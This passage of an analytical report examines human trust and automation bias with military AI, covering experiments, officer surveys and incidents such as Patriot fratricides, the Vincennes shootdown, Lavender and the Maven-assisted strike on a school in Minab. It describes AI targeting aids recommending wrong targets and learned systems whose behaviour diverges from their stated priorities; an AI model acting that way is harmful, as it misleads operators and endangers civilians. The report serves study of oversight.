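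The results also suggest that cadets were too willing to shoot, a serious problem that labels might have helped with. The paper concludes instead that cadets hesitated to shoot, because 96 percent of decisions to hold fire in the clear footage were right but only 69 percent of decisions to shoot were. If half of the clips showed an armed person, however, those figures imply that cadets shot about 98 percent of the armed people and about 44 percent of the unarmed ones. The paper's statistical model gives similar results. For a person in military clothing with incorrect labels, the estimated chance of a right decision was 94 percent if the person had a rifle and 32 percent if the person had the camera, which had an unusual shape.

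A correct label on that camera could have saved the person holding it. But the statistical model estimates one average effect of labels across all the clips in a series, including those where the weapon was obvious and cadets hardly needed help. Analyzing the camera clips alone would better test whether labels can prevent a wrongful shooting.

### Advice that states its aim

None of the studies of strikes, aircraft, robots and labels told participants how the system weighed civilian lives against the mission. Tossell and colleagues' study came closest to disclosing a priority, because the adviser gave the goal of its recommendation.

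After their three months with the assistant, the cadets chose between five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about 4 million. The other three were compromises. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured the soldiers, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The typical choice moved from saving most of the civilians to a balanced sacrifice. Cadets then received the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original choice.

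The advice added no facts, since the cadets already knew how many people would die under each option. Naming an aim apparently led half of them to reconsider how they valued soldiers' and civilians' lives. But every cadet received the advice, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answer if asked again without it. Some may also have taken the second question as a hint to reconsider.

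This result gives reasons for both caution and optimism about disclosure. People who encountered a different priority often moved towards it, at least until they heard the opposite case. An operator who did the same with a drone would agree with more of its strikes even if its decisions had not improved. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values at the same time, so that people weigh them together. The adviser's aim changed within minutes, so the study provides little evidence about how operators would respond to a priority that stayed fixed for months.

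### Does deference or aversion dominate?

The findings conflict partly because the studies used different baselines. The Israeli study compared approval of AI advice with approval of human advice. The studies by Kahn, Holbrook and their colleagues examined whether people abandoned their own answers, and the Australian study compared decisions made with and without labels. The same officer could prefer a colleague's advice to the software's and still abandon a correct judgement when the software's advice contradicted it, so aversion to AI advice does not rule out automation bias.

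How well people could check the advice probably explains much of the rest. The Australian cadets could watch the stranger for up to 20 seconds, and labels hardly affected them. In the easier aircraft trials, people could compare the visible features with a guide, and they followed wrong advice less than a fifth of the time. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory of a brief image, and they accepted more than half of the robot's wrong corrections. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the studies also differed in their participants and advisers. A single experiment that varied how clearly people could see the target would be much stronger evidence.

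Deference was strongest among people who could look at the final image for as long as they liked, so a shortage of time does not fully explain it. Warning people that a machine can err is also not enough. Both the Australian cadets and the robot's human partners received such a warning, but only the cadets, who had other information to rely on, seem to have used it.

Military background may reduce deference to AI advice, since cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians on the same task. But cadets lack the experience of targeting officers. The Israeli study is the best evidence that personnel do not automatically approve software's recommendations, because it has the most relevant participants and the most realistic system.

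The experiments do not settle the legal scholars' concern, because they left out some of the conditions most likely to produce automatic approval. One is a long record of success. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The aircraft advisers were right about half the time, and the Australian cadets saw mistakes within minutes, whereas a fielded system should err far less often.

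The experiments also lack the pressure to approve many targets quickly. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes reported target checks of under a minute to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure for targets and fatigue. Volunteers who judge a dozen cases in a quiet room have no quota or backlog. The experiments therefore suggest that people do not defer to targeting software by nature, but they do not show how people behave late in a long shift with many recommendations still to review.

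The Israeli result also suggests that disclosed priorities might matter most for high-casualty strikes. Personnel may have been wary of the software's advice on these strikes because they assumed that a fellow officer would have taken the civilians into account, but could not assume the same of a machine. If so, a statement that the system puts civilians first would probably raise approvals of those strikes, and by just as much if the software had miscounted the people in the building.

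## What do soldiers and officers say they would trust?

Israeli personnel in the targeting experiments were warier of software when a strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. Senior American officers say something similar about the AI they would trust. Surveys can cover matters the targeting experiments left out, such as who regulates a weapon. Researchers can also use surveys to ask service members what they want a system to tell them. But the answers are opinions, mostly about systems the respondents have never used.

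### Rating random descriptions

In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the American military draws its future generals and admirals. The survey used a conjoint design, in which people rate complete descriptions of a thing instead of saying how much they care about each feature.

Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary". The description gave nine attributes of the technology, and a computer picked the level of each at random. For example, an officer might read about a fully autonomous airborne strike system that has moderate precision, kills 20 to 22 civilians and saves 200 to 220 soldiers. Each officer read nine descriptions and, after each one, rated trust in the technology from 1 ("strong distrust") to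 5 ("strong trust").

Choosing the systems' attributes at random lets researchers isolate the effect of each one. On average, systems with maximum precision are like those with moderate precision in every other respect, so any difference in their ratings comes from precision or chance. Asking officers directly whether precision matters would reveal little, because nearly all of them would presumably say yes.

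Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, for a total of over 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They were a convenience sample and do not represent the US military as a whole. The table shows average trust after Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. The figures marked "about" follow from the averages and effects that Lushenko reports.

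| Attribute | Levels included | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air, space | No clear difference |
| Purpose | Strikes, protection, intelligence collection, communication relay | Strikes about .61, protection .66, intelligence .68 |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial, maximum | .59, .62, .70 |
| Autonomy | Manual, shared control, full | Shared .68, full .59 |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 upwards | Fewest about .78, most .47 |
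| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards | Fewest .58 |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium, high | High .67 |
| Regulation | None, US, international | About .58, .66, .67 |
| Other countries using it | China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel, Saudi Arabia | No clear difference |

Trust ratings for systems with moderate and maximum precision differ by a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. Ratings for systems that caused the fewest and the most civilian casualties differ by about one and a quarter points. Even so, the systems that killed the most civilians were rated about 2.9, only slightly below neutral.

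Officers preferred shared control to both full autonomy and manual operation. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by a further .12. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable".

Regulation apparently raised trust whether it was American or international. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but the two had almost the same effect, and the difference was not statistically significant.

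The article presents these results as evidence about AI that advises leaders on strategy, but the officers read about a technology that the Army uses in a war. Lushenko's Modern War Institute article treats the same survey as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. The battlefield reading fits the question better, because the descriptions with strikes and full autonomy were of autonomous weapons.

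### Do officers put civilians first?

The nine attributes did not include transparency or a statement of priorities. Officers learned how many people the technology killed and saved, which an operator cannot know in advance, but not whether civilians died because the system gave them little weight or because it mistook them for soldiers. The survey therefore cannot show whether officers would trust a drone more if it came with a promise to spare civilians.

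The experiment may still give some idea of which priorities officers would like a system to have, but it doesn't show that they put civilians far above the mission. Civilian casualties changed trust by .31, and a high instead of a medium contribution to the mission changed it by only .05, but the size of an effect depends on the levels the researcher chose. Going from a couple of dead civilians to hundreds is an enormous change, while going from "medium" to "high" is vague and perhaps small. If the mission levels had run from losing the war to winning it, the mission might have mattered more.

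Lushenko also found that officers trusted a system less once it killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. This resembles the strict ranking with a limit described earlier, in which no mission value can justify an unacceptable level of harm. But officers who trust a system less may still be willing to use it, and some reasoned differently. One judged systems by the "ratio of civilian casualties to US soldiers saved" and would accept civilian deaths if at least as many soldiers were saved.

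Suppose a system would kill 30 civilians and save 40 soldiers. An officer with a firm limit of 22 civilian deaths would reject it, and the officer who goes by the ratio would accept it. Both could honestly say that they care about civilians. Since the survey averages over such people, engineers could not take its results and write a goal function that every officer would endorse. (The laws of war don't set either rule. They forbid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.)

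The officers may have been rating more than reliability. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and sets aside whether its conduct is rightful. But an officer who has just read that a system kills hundreds of civilians already knows how it performs, so a low rating looks more like disapproval. If so, officers' trust depends on whether a system serves their goals, as Lee and See's definition implies, and its priorities ought to matter to them.

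Junior personnel may want different priorities from their commanders. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 American students training to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. A display showing that a drone would risk a misidentification to complete its task might reassure junior officers but alarm senior ones.

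An older survey by Macdonald and Schneider suggests that danger to friendly troops also affects trust. Soldiers who direct air support from the ground trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. The soldiers may have doubted that a pilot far from the battle would see what they saw. They were probably not worried about a machine's values, because people flew those drones by remote control.

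### When researchers ask about transparency

Other researchers have asked about transparency directly. Galliott and Wyatt, of the University of New South Wales, surveyed cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019 about the design of autonomous weapons. One list of factors included how well the cadets could understand how a system works, how easy it is to use and how well it serves their purpose. A second list covered features of a robot:

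- a way to find out who authorised its actions
- a description of its planned actions
- a way to determine the level of risk it would assume in targeting decisions
- confirmation that it had understood a command
- its level of confidence in the decisions behind its actions

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that making a weapon easy to use would be less of a barrier to trusted deployment than making its decision-making robust, transparent and reliable, and ensuring that its supervisors can meaningfully monitor it.

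The item about risk comes closest to a disclosed priority. A robot that will strike at a 10 percent risk to bystanders but not at 15 percent has, in effect, a limit on risk or a weight assigned to it, and a cadet who knew the figure could predict some of the robot's decisions. The wording makes it unclear whether the risk is to civilians, friendly troops or the robot.

The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says* reports that 47 active-duty military students, when interviewed, regarded transparency as more critical to accepting an autonomous system than usefulness or ease of use. The researchers asked mostly open-ended questions and sorted the answers into categories afterwards. They found no significant difference between branches of the military, but with 47 people they could easily have missed one.

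The students had a broad idea of transparency. Lisa Matsuyama, the paper's lead author, describes it as understanding what a system can do, why the operator is using it and why it is needed. A briefing on the mission and the test results could provide all of that without explaining how the system resolves conflicts between protecting civilians and completing the mission. The interviews were also about autonomous systems in general, so they are only loosely connected to weapons.

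Lushenko cites British research as a sign that officers elsewhere think about AI in much the same way. *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025) concerns the use of science or technology to take people beyond normal physical or mental limits. Transparency and accountability together make up one of its nine ethical principles. But the study adds little here, because a soldier who wants to know what a drug will do to his body needs quite different information from an operator who wants to know how a drone chooses targets.

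### What soldiers asked for in their own words

For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues surveyed over 130 soldiers, most of them American, between December 2023 and September 2024, some after mock battles and others online. In the part most relevant to autonomous weapons, 88 people answered 15 open questions meant to guide engineers who build fully autonomous lethal systems. Soldiers from the same pool also gave 140 responses to a second questionnaire, rating how far they agreed with ten statements about battlefield robots, armed or unarmed.

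Opinions on lethal autonomy ranged from never using it to letting the AI identify, target and engage by itself. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and target detection. They expected autonomous weapons to make units more lethal and more likely to survive, but did not see them as teammates or "battle buddies", the comparison the Army's trust questionnaire uses.

Many asked how a weapon tells friend from foe, how accurately it does so, how often it had succeeded and failed on similar missions, and at what ranges it is safe and effective. They also wanted the weapon to show its status and explain how it reached its output, and they wanted controls at every stage, including an emergency stop. Decision-makers most wanted to try a weapon themselves in difficult conditions. Their second choice was to hear from soldiers who had done so. They also wanted tests by outsiders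 with no stake in the result.

These requests are mostly for reasons and test records. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report the weight a weapon gives to civilians as a theme, although avoiding collateral damage was one reason for wanting an emergency stop. Perhaps soldiers assume that the rules of engagement settle the priorities and that their own job is to make sure the machine works, or perhaps they did not think of priorities as something a machine could disclose. Soldiers who ask for transparency may therefore not be asking for disclosed priorities.

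Two smaller groups said how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output. One group of 22 considered three targets (a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle) at different stages between finding them and attacking them. A pilot group of 10 considered cases under "weapons tight" rules, which allow fire only at targets identified as hostile, and "weapons free" rules, which allow fire at anything not identified as friendly. Soldiers wanted at least 60 percent confidence, and 70 to 80 percent on average.

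By the rule given earlier, firing at 75 percent confidence makes sense if a mistaken strike is three times as bad as a missed target. But in their written answers, soldiers wanted at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 percent, with no chance of hitting their own side. A 90 percent threshold for firing would mean that a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, and no threshold short of certainty would satisfy someone who tolerates no friendly fire. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the confidence questions also covered steps less drastic than firing, and the groups were tiny. Still, they suggest that a force can't work out its priorities just by asking soldiers for a percentage.

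### Statements about the US Air Force

The US Air Force plans to use AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Tucker (September 2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions before they became comfortable with the agents. This and the public statements below are opinions about what will build trust, and the speakers offered no measurements.

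*‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports remarks made at a conference that month by Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of Epirus, which sells directed-energy weapons against drones. Hiatt said an airman with seconds to respond to a mass attack will press the button after learning that the weapon works, does little collateral damage, costs little per shot and saves scarce interceptors. He expects people to start inside the loop and end up outside it. His list does not include what the system would do when these considerations conflict, for instance when using a scarce interceptor would be safer for people on the ground.

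Officials and former officials have mostly recommended experience and good management. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said simulations and exercises would be key to trust in the uncrewed jets that will fly alongside fighter pilots. MeriTalk reports that Joe Chapa, the service's director of innovation, argued that leadership, culture and risk management must build trust because technical transparency cannot do it alone. He sees modern AI as becoming more powerful and harder to explain.

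In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, General Luke Cropsey proposed that the Air Force give AI only narrow tasks at first, so that operators have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like and can second-guess them. This fits the convoy experiments, where people caught more of the agent's errors when they could compare its reason with what they already knew. On a panel recorded in the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Cropsey described the five-year goal as "high trust human machine teams", which is riskier than aiming for calibrated trust unless the machines are reliable enough to justify it.

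### From answers to use

Soldiers can tell a researcher that transparency is essential without making the effort to use it. Students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study usually left the fuller display closed when they had the choice. Soldiers with lives at stake might be more diligent, but their survey answers don't prove that they would be.

Soldiers in the Army survey asked for test records, but these can change behaviour without improving it. West Point cadets followed an adviser more often when they read that it was "extensively tested", although it was no more accurate than the other adviser.

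Questions about AI in general are even less closely tied to whether someone would use a particular system. To measure trust in AI, Kahn and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting". An officer could strongly agree with that statement and still refuse to let a particular drone fire.

Asking about hypothetical systems causes its own problems. Some of Lushenko's random descriptions made little sense, such as a communications relay that kills civilians, and the officers rated them without the fear and lack of sleep of a real crisis. When Lushenko repeated one description at the end, 87 percent of the answers matched the earlier ones. This shows that the officers' views held steady for a few minutes, which isn't enough to predict how they would feel after a month with a real weapon. Mezzacappa and colleagues want future questions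 to follow hands-on use of a specific system, so that soldiers speculate less.

Professional norms probably influence the answers too. Officers learn to protect civilians and obey the law, and they know what a good officer is supposed to say. Varying nine attributes at once makes it harder to give the approved answer, but hundreds of civilian deaths stand out in any description. The influence of these norms makes it hard to tell an officer's own priorities from the profession's, but it doesn't make the answers false, because the same norms also govern how officers act.

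Lushenko notes that officers may have to adopt AI because politicians and senior commanders order it. A unit might then rely on a weapon its members distrust, and their distrust would show only in smaller decisions, such as how often they check its targets or how quickly they take back control.

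## What do systems used in war and in service show?

Systems in service, unlike surveys, leave a record of what people did, and often of who died as a result. None of the best-known cases involves an autonomous weapon that listed its priorities for its operator. The closest case is a safety system on American fighter jets. The others involve two air-defence weapons, Patriot and Aegis, and two decision-support systems, Israel's Lavender and the Pentagon's Maven.

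### A jet that takes over from its pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a jet that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fielding it on F-16s in 2014. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When there is barely room left to recover, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Air University, the Air Force's education arm, describes flying a working aircraft into the ground as a leading cause of pilot deaths. These crashes sometimes happen because the pilot has passed out in a tight turn.

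Engineers ranked the main requirements of the collision-avoidance system Auto GCAS in this order: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. In line with the first requirement, the system inhibits itself if it can't verify the readings from its orientation sensors, because a mistaken manoeuvre could fly the jet into the ground, according to the FAA VAIL project's introduction to the system. The second requirement makes it wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so that it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying. A system that never acted would satisfy the first two requirements if they were taken literally, so the engineers needed tolerances, much like the limit that softens a strict ranking.

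A pilot who knows the order of priorities can predict behaviour that the system's name does not suggest. The system may do nothing in an emergency because its sensor data appear unreliable, and it acts too late for pilots to rely on it routinely when flying low. Pilots also see two arrowheads on their display, which move toward each other and meet when the system is about to take over.

Joseph Lyons, who also led the work on security robots, and Nhut Ho studied pilots' trust in the Air Force collision avoidance system. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on the system not activating needlessly, on manoeuvres that resembled their own, and on training that demonstrated its reliability. Lyons and colleagues also surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots online. Less experienced pilots trusted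 the system about as much as veterans did but showed more potential for complacency, which suggests that pilots with the same trust scores can have different habits.

One pilot predicted that pilots would switch off the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) after a single mistake, according to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). However, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that F-16 pilots interviewed during the study's first year generally trusted the system. They blamed faults on hardware, and their trust grew when they heard that it had saved lives.

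Ho and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the arrowheads could change how pilots flew. A pilot who can see exactly when the system will step in might start flying closer to that limit. Similarly, if a drone's screen showed the level of civilian risk below which it would strike, an operator keen to attack might look for ways to get the estimate just under that level.

The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn, and the system pulled his jet out of the resulting dive. Cases like this show that the system works and that pilots leave it on, but an unconscious pilot can't decide whether to rely on it. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) conclude that the system's design and testing promoted calibrated trust, but they based this on the system's history and its engineers' views, not on a count of good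 and bad overrides.

It is also unclear how much the ranking contributed, because nobody has compared pilots who knew it with pilots who did not. It may have mattered most for acceptance. Engineers flew early versions in the 1980s, and *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on aviation safety, treats the long delay before the system entered service as a case where distrust led to deaths. A promise not to interfere with the pilot addresses that distrust directly. Pilots can easily welcome this promise because the system is designed to save the jet, which they also want. A targeting system, by contrast, has to weigh its operator's aims against other people's lives, and operators may disagree about the right balance.

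### Patriot and the missile that was an aircraft

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April they hit the US Navy F/A-18 mentioned at the start.

In the Tornado case, the battery's operators saw a track that the computer had labelled an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like theirs. The aircraft did not answer their electronic query. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

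British investigators found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad. Engineers had based them on the many types in use around the world, not on the threat from Iraq. The operators' training had covered generic threats and taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its path changed.

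Broad criteria imply a priority, which is that failing to recognise a real missile is worse than mistaking an aircraft for one. That can be reasonable when many missiles and few friendly aircraft are in the air. In Iraq in 2003, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile labels would have been wrong.

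The operators might have hesitated if they had known how readily the computer applied the label. They would not have learned this from a statement of priorities, but they could have learned it from a note that the label "also fits fast aircraft descending towards the battery", if they had practised using the note.

The F/A-18 case involved a different gap in the operators' knowledge. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, a command post saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile and ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The command post seems to have expected a person to make another decision before the battery fired. A clear display of the active mode and what the battery would do next could plausibly have saved the pilot.

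The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. More control would help only if operators had other information to check Patriot's label for a target against. The board also found that the electronic queries used to identify friendly aircraft often failed and that batteries had poor information about what was flying around them.

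### What the Vincennes crew overrode

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In a common account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified an airliner and the crew overrode it, which would make the case an example of algorithm aversion.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not support this version. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no correct identification to override. They could have worked out what it was from the system's data, since the ship's recordings show that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But a crew member reported a military code associated with the F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. The investigators thought he might have picked up a signal from an aircraft on the ground at the airport, which served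 both civilian and military flights.

From then on, others in the control room treated the contact as an F-14. They told the captain that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although the recordings showed it still climbing. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The aircraft did not respond to radio warnings. About seven minutes after it took off, the captain ordered his crew to fire, and none of the ship's automatic doctrine statements triggered the firing.

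Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and correctly judged that it was not a threat, though his ship was not the one in a gun battle.

Better disclosure could plausibly have helped, but the missing information was much simpler than a list of priorities. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so to learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare figures over time on a smaller display. The official review recommended improving how the ship displayed altitude. An upward arrow beside the aircraft's symbol would have shown everyone that it was climbing, contrary to the spoken reports. The arrow might still have failed, because people who expected an attack had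 already misread figures in front of them.

### Twenty seconds per name

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system that, by some accounts, helped choose people to kill in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published the claims of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender had rated people by how likely they were to be militants and at one point marked up to 37,000 of them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man.

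The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90 percent accurate. They said that in the early weeks of the war, commanders allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant targeted. If this is right, officers knew the system's test results and how many civilian deaths commanders would accept for a target.

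The Israeli army rejected much of this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

A week later, The Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 talk that makes part of the army's denial hard to accept. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find new suspects who resembled known militants. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The recording supports the claim that such software existed, but it does not show how carefully officers checked its output during the war. The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous officer's description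 of one stage of the work, and it may not be typical of every unit or period.

If the figure is accurate, an officer could approve 180 names an hour. If 90 percent of the names were correct, about 18 of them would be wrong. Checking that a target was a man would catch only the mistakes that involved women. An officer who checked nothing else would accept a wrongly marked man as readily as a correctly marked one, so the officer's d-prime for men would be zero.

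Under the rule given earlier, 90 percent confidence is enough to justify a strike only if a mistaken strike is less than nine times as bad as a missed target. This comparison leaves out harm to anyone else in the building.

Disclosing priorities more fully would probably have changed little. An officer who knows that a rule permits 15 civilian deaths can predict which strikes will go ahead, but this doesn't make the civilians any safer. Giving officers the evidence behind each name, and the time and authority to reject the name, could have helped. Israeli personnel were wary of AI in an experiment, but that wariness may not last when they are ordered to approve many names quickly.

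### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven, built by Palantir, combines intelligence on a map and helps staff plan strikes. Senior officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

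One of the first day's targets was the site of a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and Iranian state media put the total at 182. The New York Times (2026) reported that by March an American military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, possibly because of outdated targeting data.

The school had once shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school. The Decoder reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The record in that database was not updated and was more than ten years old.

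Sources told CNN's Zachary Cohen that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date and approved the strikes for the sake of "expediency". Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* adds that two sources thought this directly contributed to the attack on the school. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* explains that the alerts were in the database used to develop targets, and that a senior officer had to approve each target before it could join a strike list.

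The alerts disclosed uncertainty, but commanders went ahead anyway, perhaps partly because so many targets had alerts. Suppose that 500 of the first 1,000 targets had one and that 5 of those 500 were wrong. Checking all 500 at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, or about one working day for ten analysts. That delay is small compared with the harm of striking a school, but commanders in a hurry might expect any single check to find nothing.

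An alert such as "Record ten years old" also doesn't show what has changed. In the first convoy experiment, people accepted more wrong advice when the reason for a detour included a similarly vague detail, the age of a report. "New fence and separate entrance since this record; possible school" would have given a commander a specific reason to stop. The military already had that information, or something close to it, in the tool the analyst used.

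AI's role in the strike is only partly established. Commanders used Maven in the first day's campaign, and people had to approve its targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the military's review said Maven had recommended the site because military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. That would be automation bias, but the evidence is anonymous testimony about an unpublished inquiry.

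Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials who instead blamed people for feeding the system stale data. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since software can repeat a human error and its users can then trust the result too much. The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model connected to Maven, is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that it does not create targets directly.

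The UN mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building on purpose, and rejected the possibility that they hit it by accident while attacking the base next door, as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*. The forces could still have been mistaken, because they could have deliberately aimed at the building while wrongly believing that it was military. The mission also found that they had acted recklessly before the strike, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), which fits the reports of bypassed alerts.

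A statement that Maven put civilians first would not have saved the school, because the record described it as a military site. But priorities did matter in how the Pentagon set up the process. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Larry Lewis, who has advised the government on reducing civilian harm, said that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent it, and so do not get them. Harici reports that cuts before the war had also reduced Central Command's team of ten civilian-harm specialists to one full-time employee, and Bloomberg's sources said that no such specialist assessed the site.

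An accurate display of those priorities might have read "Ranks targets by military value; does not check for recent civilian use". This wording is hypothetical, since nobody has published Maven's actual ranking rules. Such a display would have warned commanders that a target's high rank did not mean anyone had checked for children.

### What a case can and cannot establish

Each of these disasters had several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented it. At Minab, the causes included an old record, a disconnected tool, bypassed alerts, a rush to find targets and too few specialists. An investigator can show that a commander had a warning and went ahead, but it is much harder to show that a clearer warning would have changed the decision, because nobody can repeat the event with a different display.

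The records also differ greatly in quality. Fogarty's team had recordings from the ship's computers, so they could separate what Aegis detected from what the crew reported. For Lavender, the public has conflicting accounts from anonymous officers and the army. The Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab in late November 2026, according to O'Connor, although Cohen reports that the investigator submitted them in April. As of early July, commanders had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike.

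Successes are even harder to find. If alerts about old intelligence had led officers to remove 50 wrong targets from the Iran lists but had failed to stop one, the public would know only about the failure. Auto GCAS is unusual because the jet records what happens when the system intervenes, so the Air Force can count the pilots the system has saved. There is no comparable public count of strikes that operators rightly refused after reading a display.

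The people who provide these accounts often have a stake in them. Blaming the operators protects a system's manufacturer and the officials who bought it, whereas the commanders who approved its targets are better protected if the software is blamed. The operators and the software can both be at fault, as the Patriot inquiries found. The full data from a strike usually belong to the armed force that carried it out.

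## Can an operator know that a weapon follows its stated priorities?

Investigators can sometimes establish after a disaster what a system was doing and why, but an operator has to judge in advance what it will do, usually without seeing the code or the test data. If a drone's display reads "Abandons a strike if civilians may be in the blast area", this is a prediction, and it justifies trust only if the drone behaves that way. If the drone doesn't, the display does harm, because an operator who hadn't been told its priorities would probably have looked harder for bystanders.

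### Why the statement may be wrong

Engineers may have left something out when they turned the priority into software. For example, the drone might count people in the open but not indoors, because its designers had no good way to estimate how many are at home. It could then strike a car parked against an occupied house without breaking any rule in its code. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. The drone's statement has all of these faults until someone decides what probability counts as "may", how far the blast area extends and who counts as a civilian.

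With a learned system, the problem can be harder to see because nobody wrote the rule. Engineers might train a drone to hold fire near civilians, using footage in which civilians mostly appear in groups and in daylight. The drone might instead learn to hold fire near groups in daylight. It would pass any test that resembles the training footage, but it might still fire on a car beside a lone shepherd at dusk. According to the guidebook, the performance of black-box software, whose inner workings testers cannot inspect, is unknown in untested scenarios.

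Even a correct rule depends on sensor data, which can be wrong, as the Patriot crews found in 2003. An enemy may also try to cause sensor errors. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes.

A software update can also make a weapon's stated priorities inaccurate. The directive encourages fast updates by requiring officials to verify, before a weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

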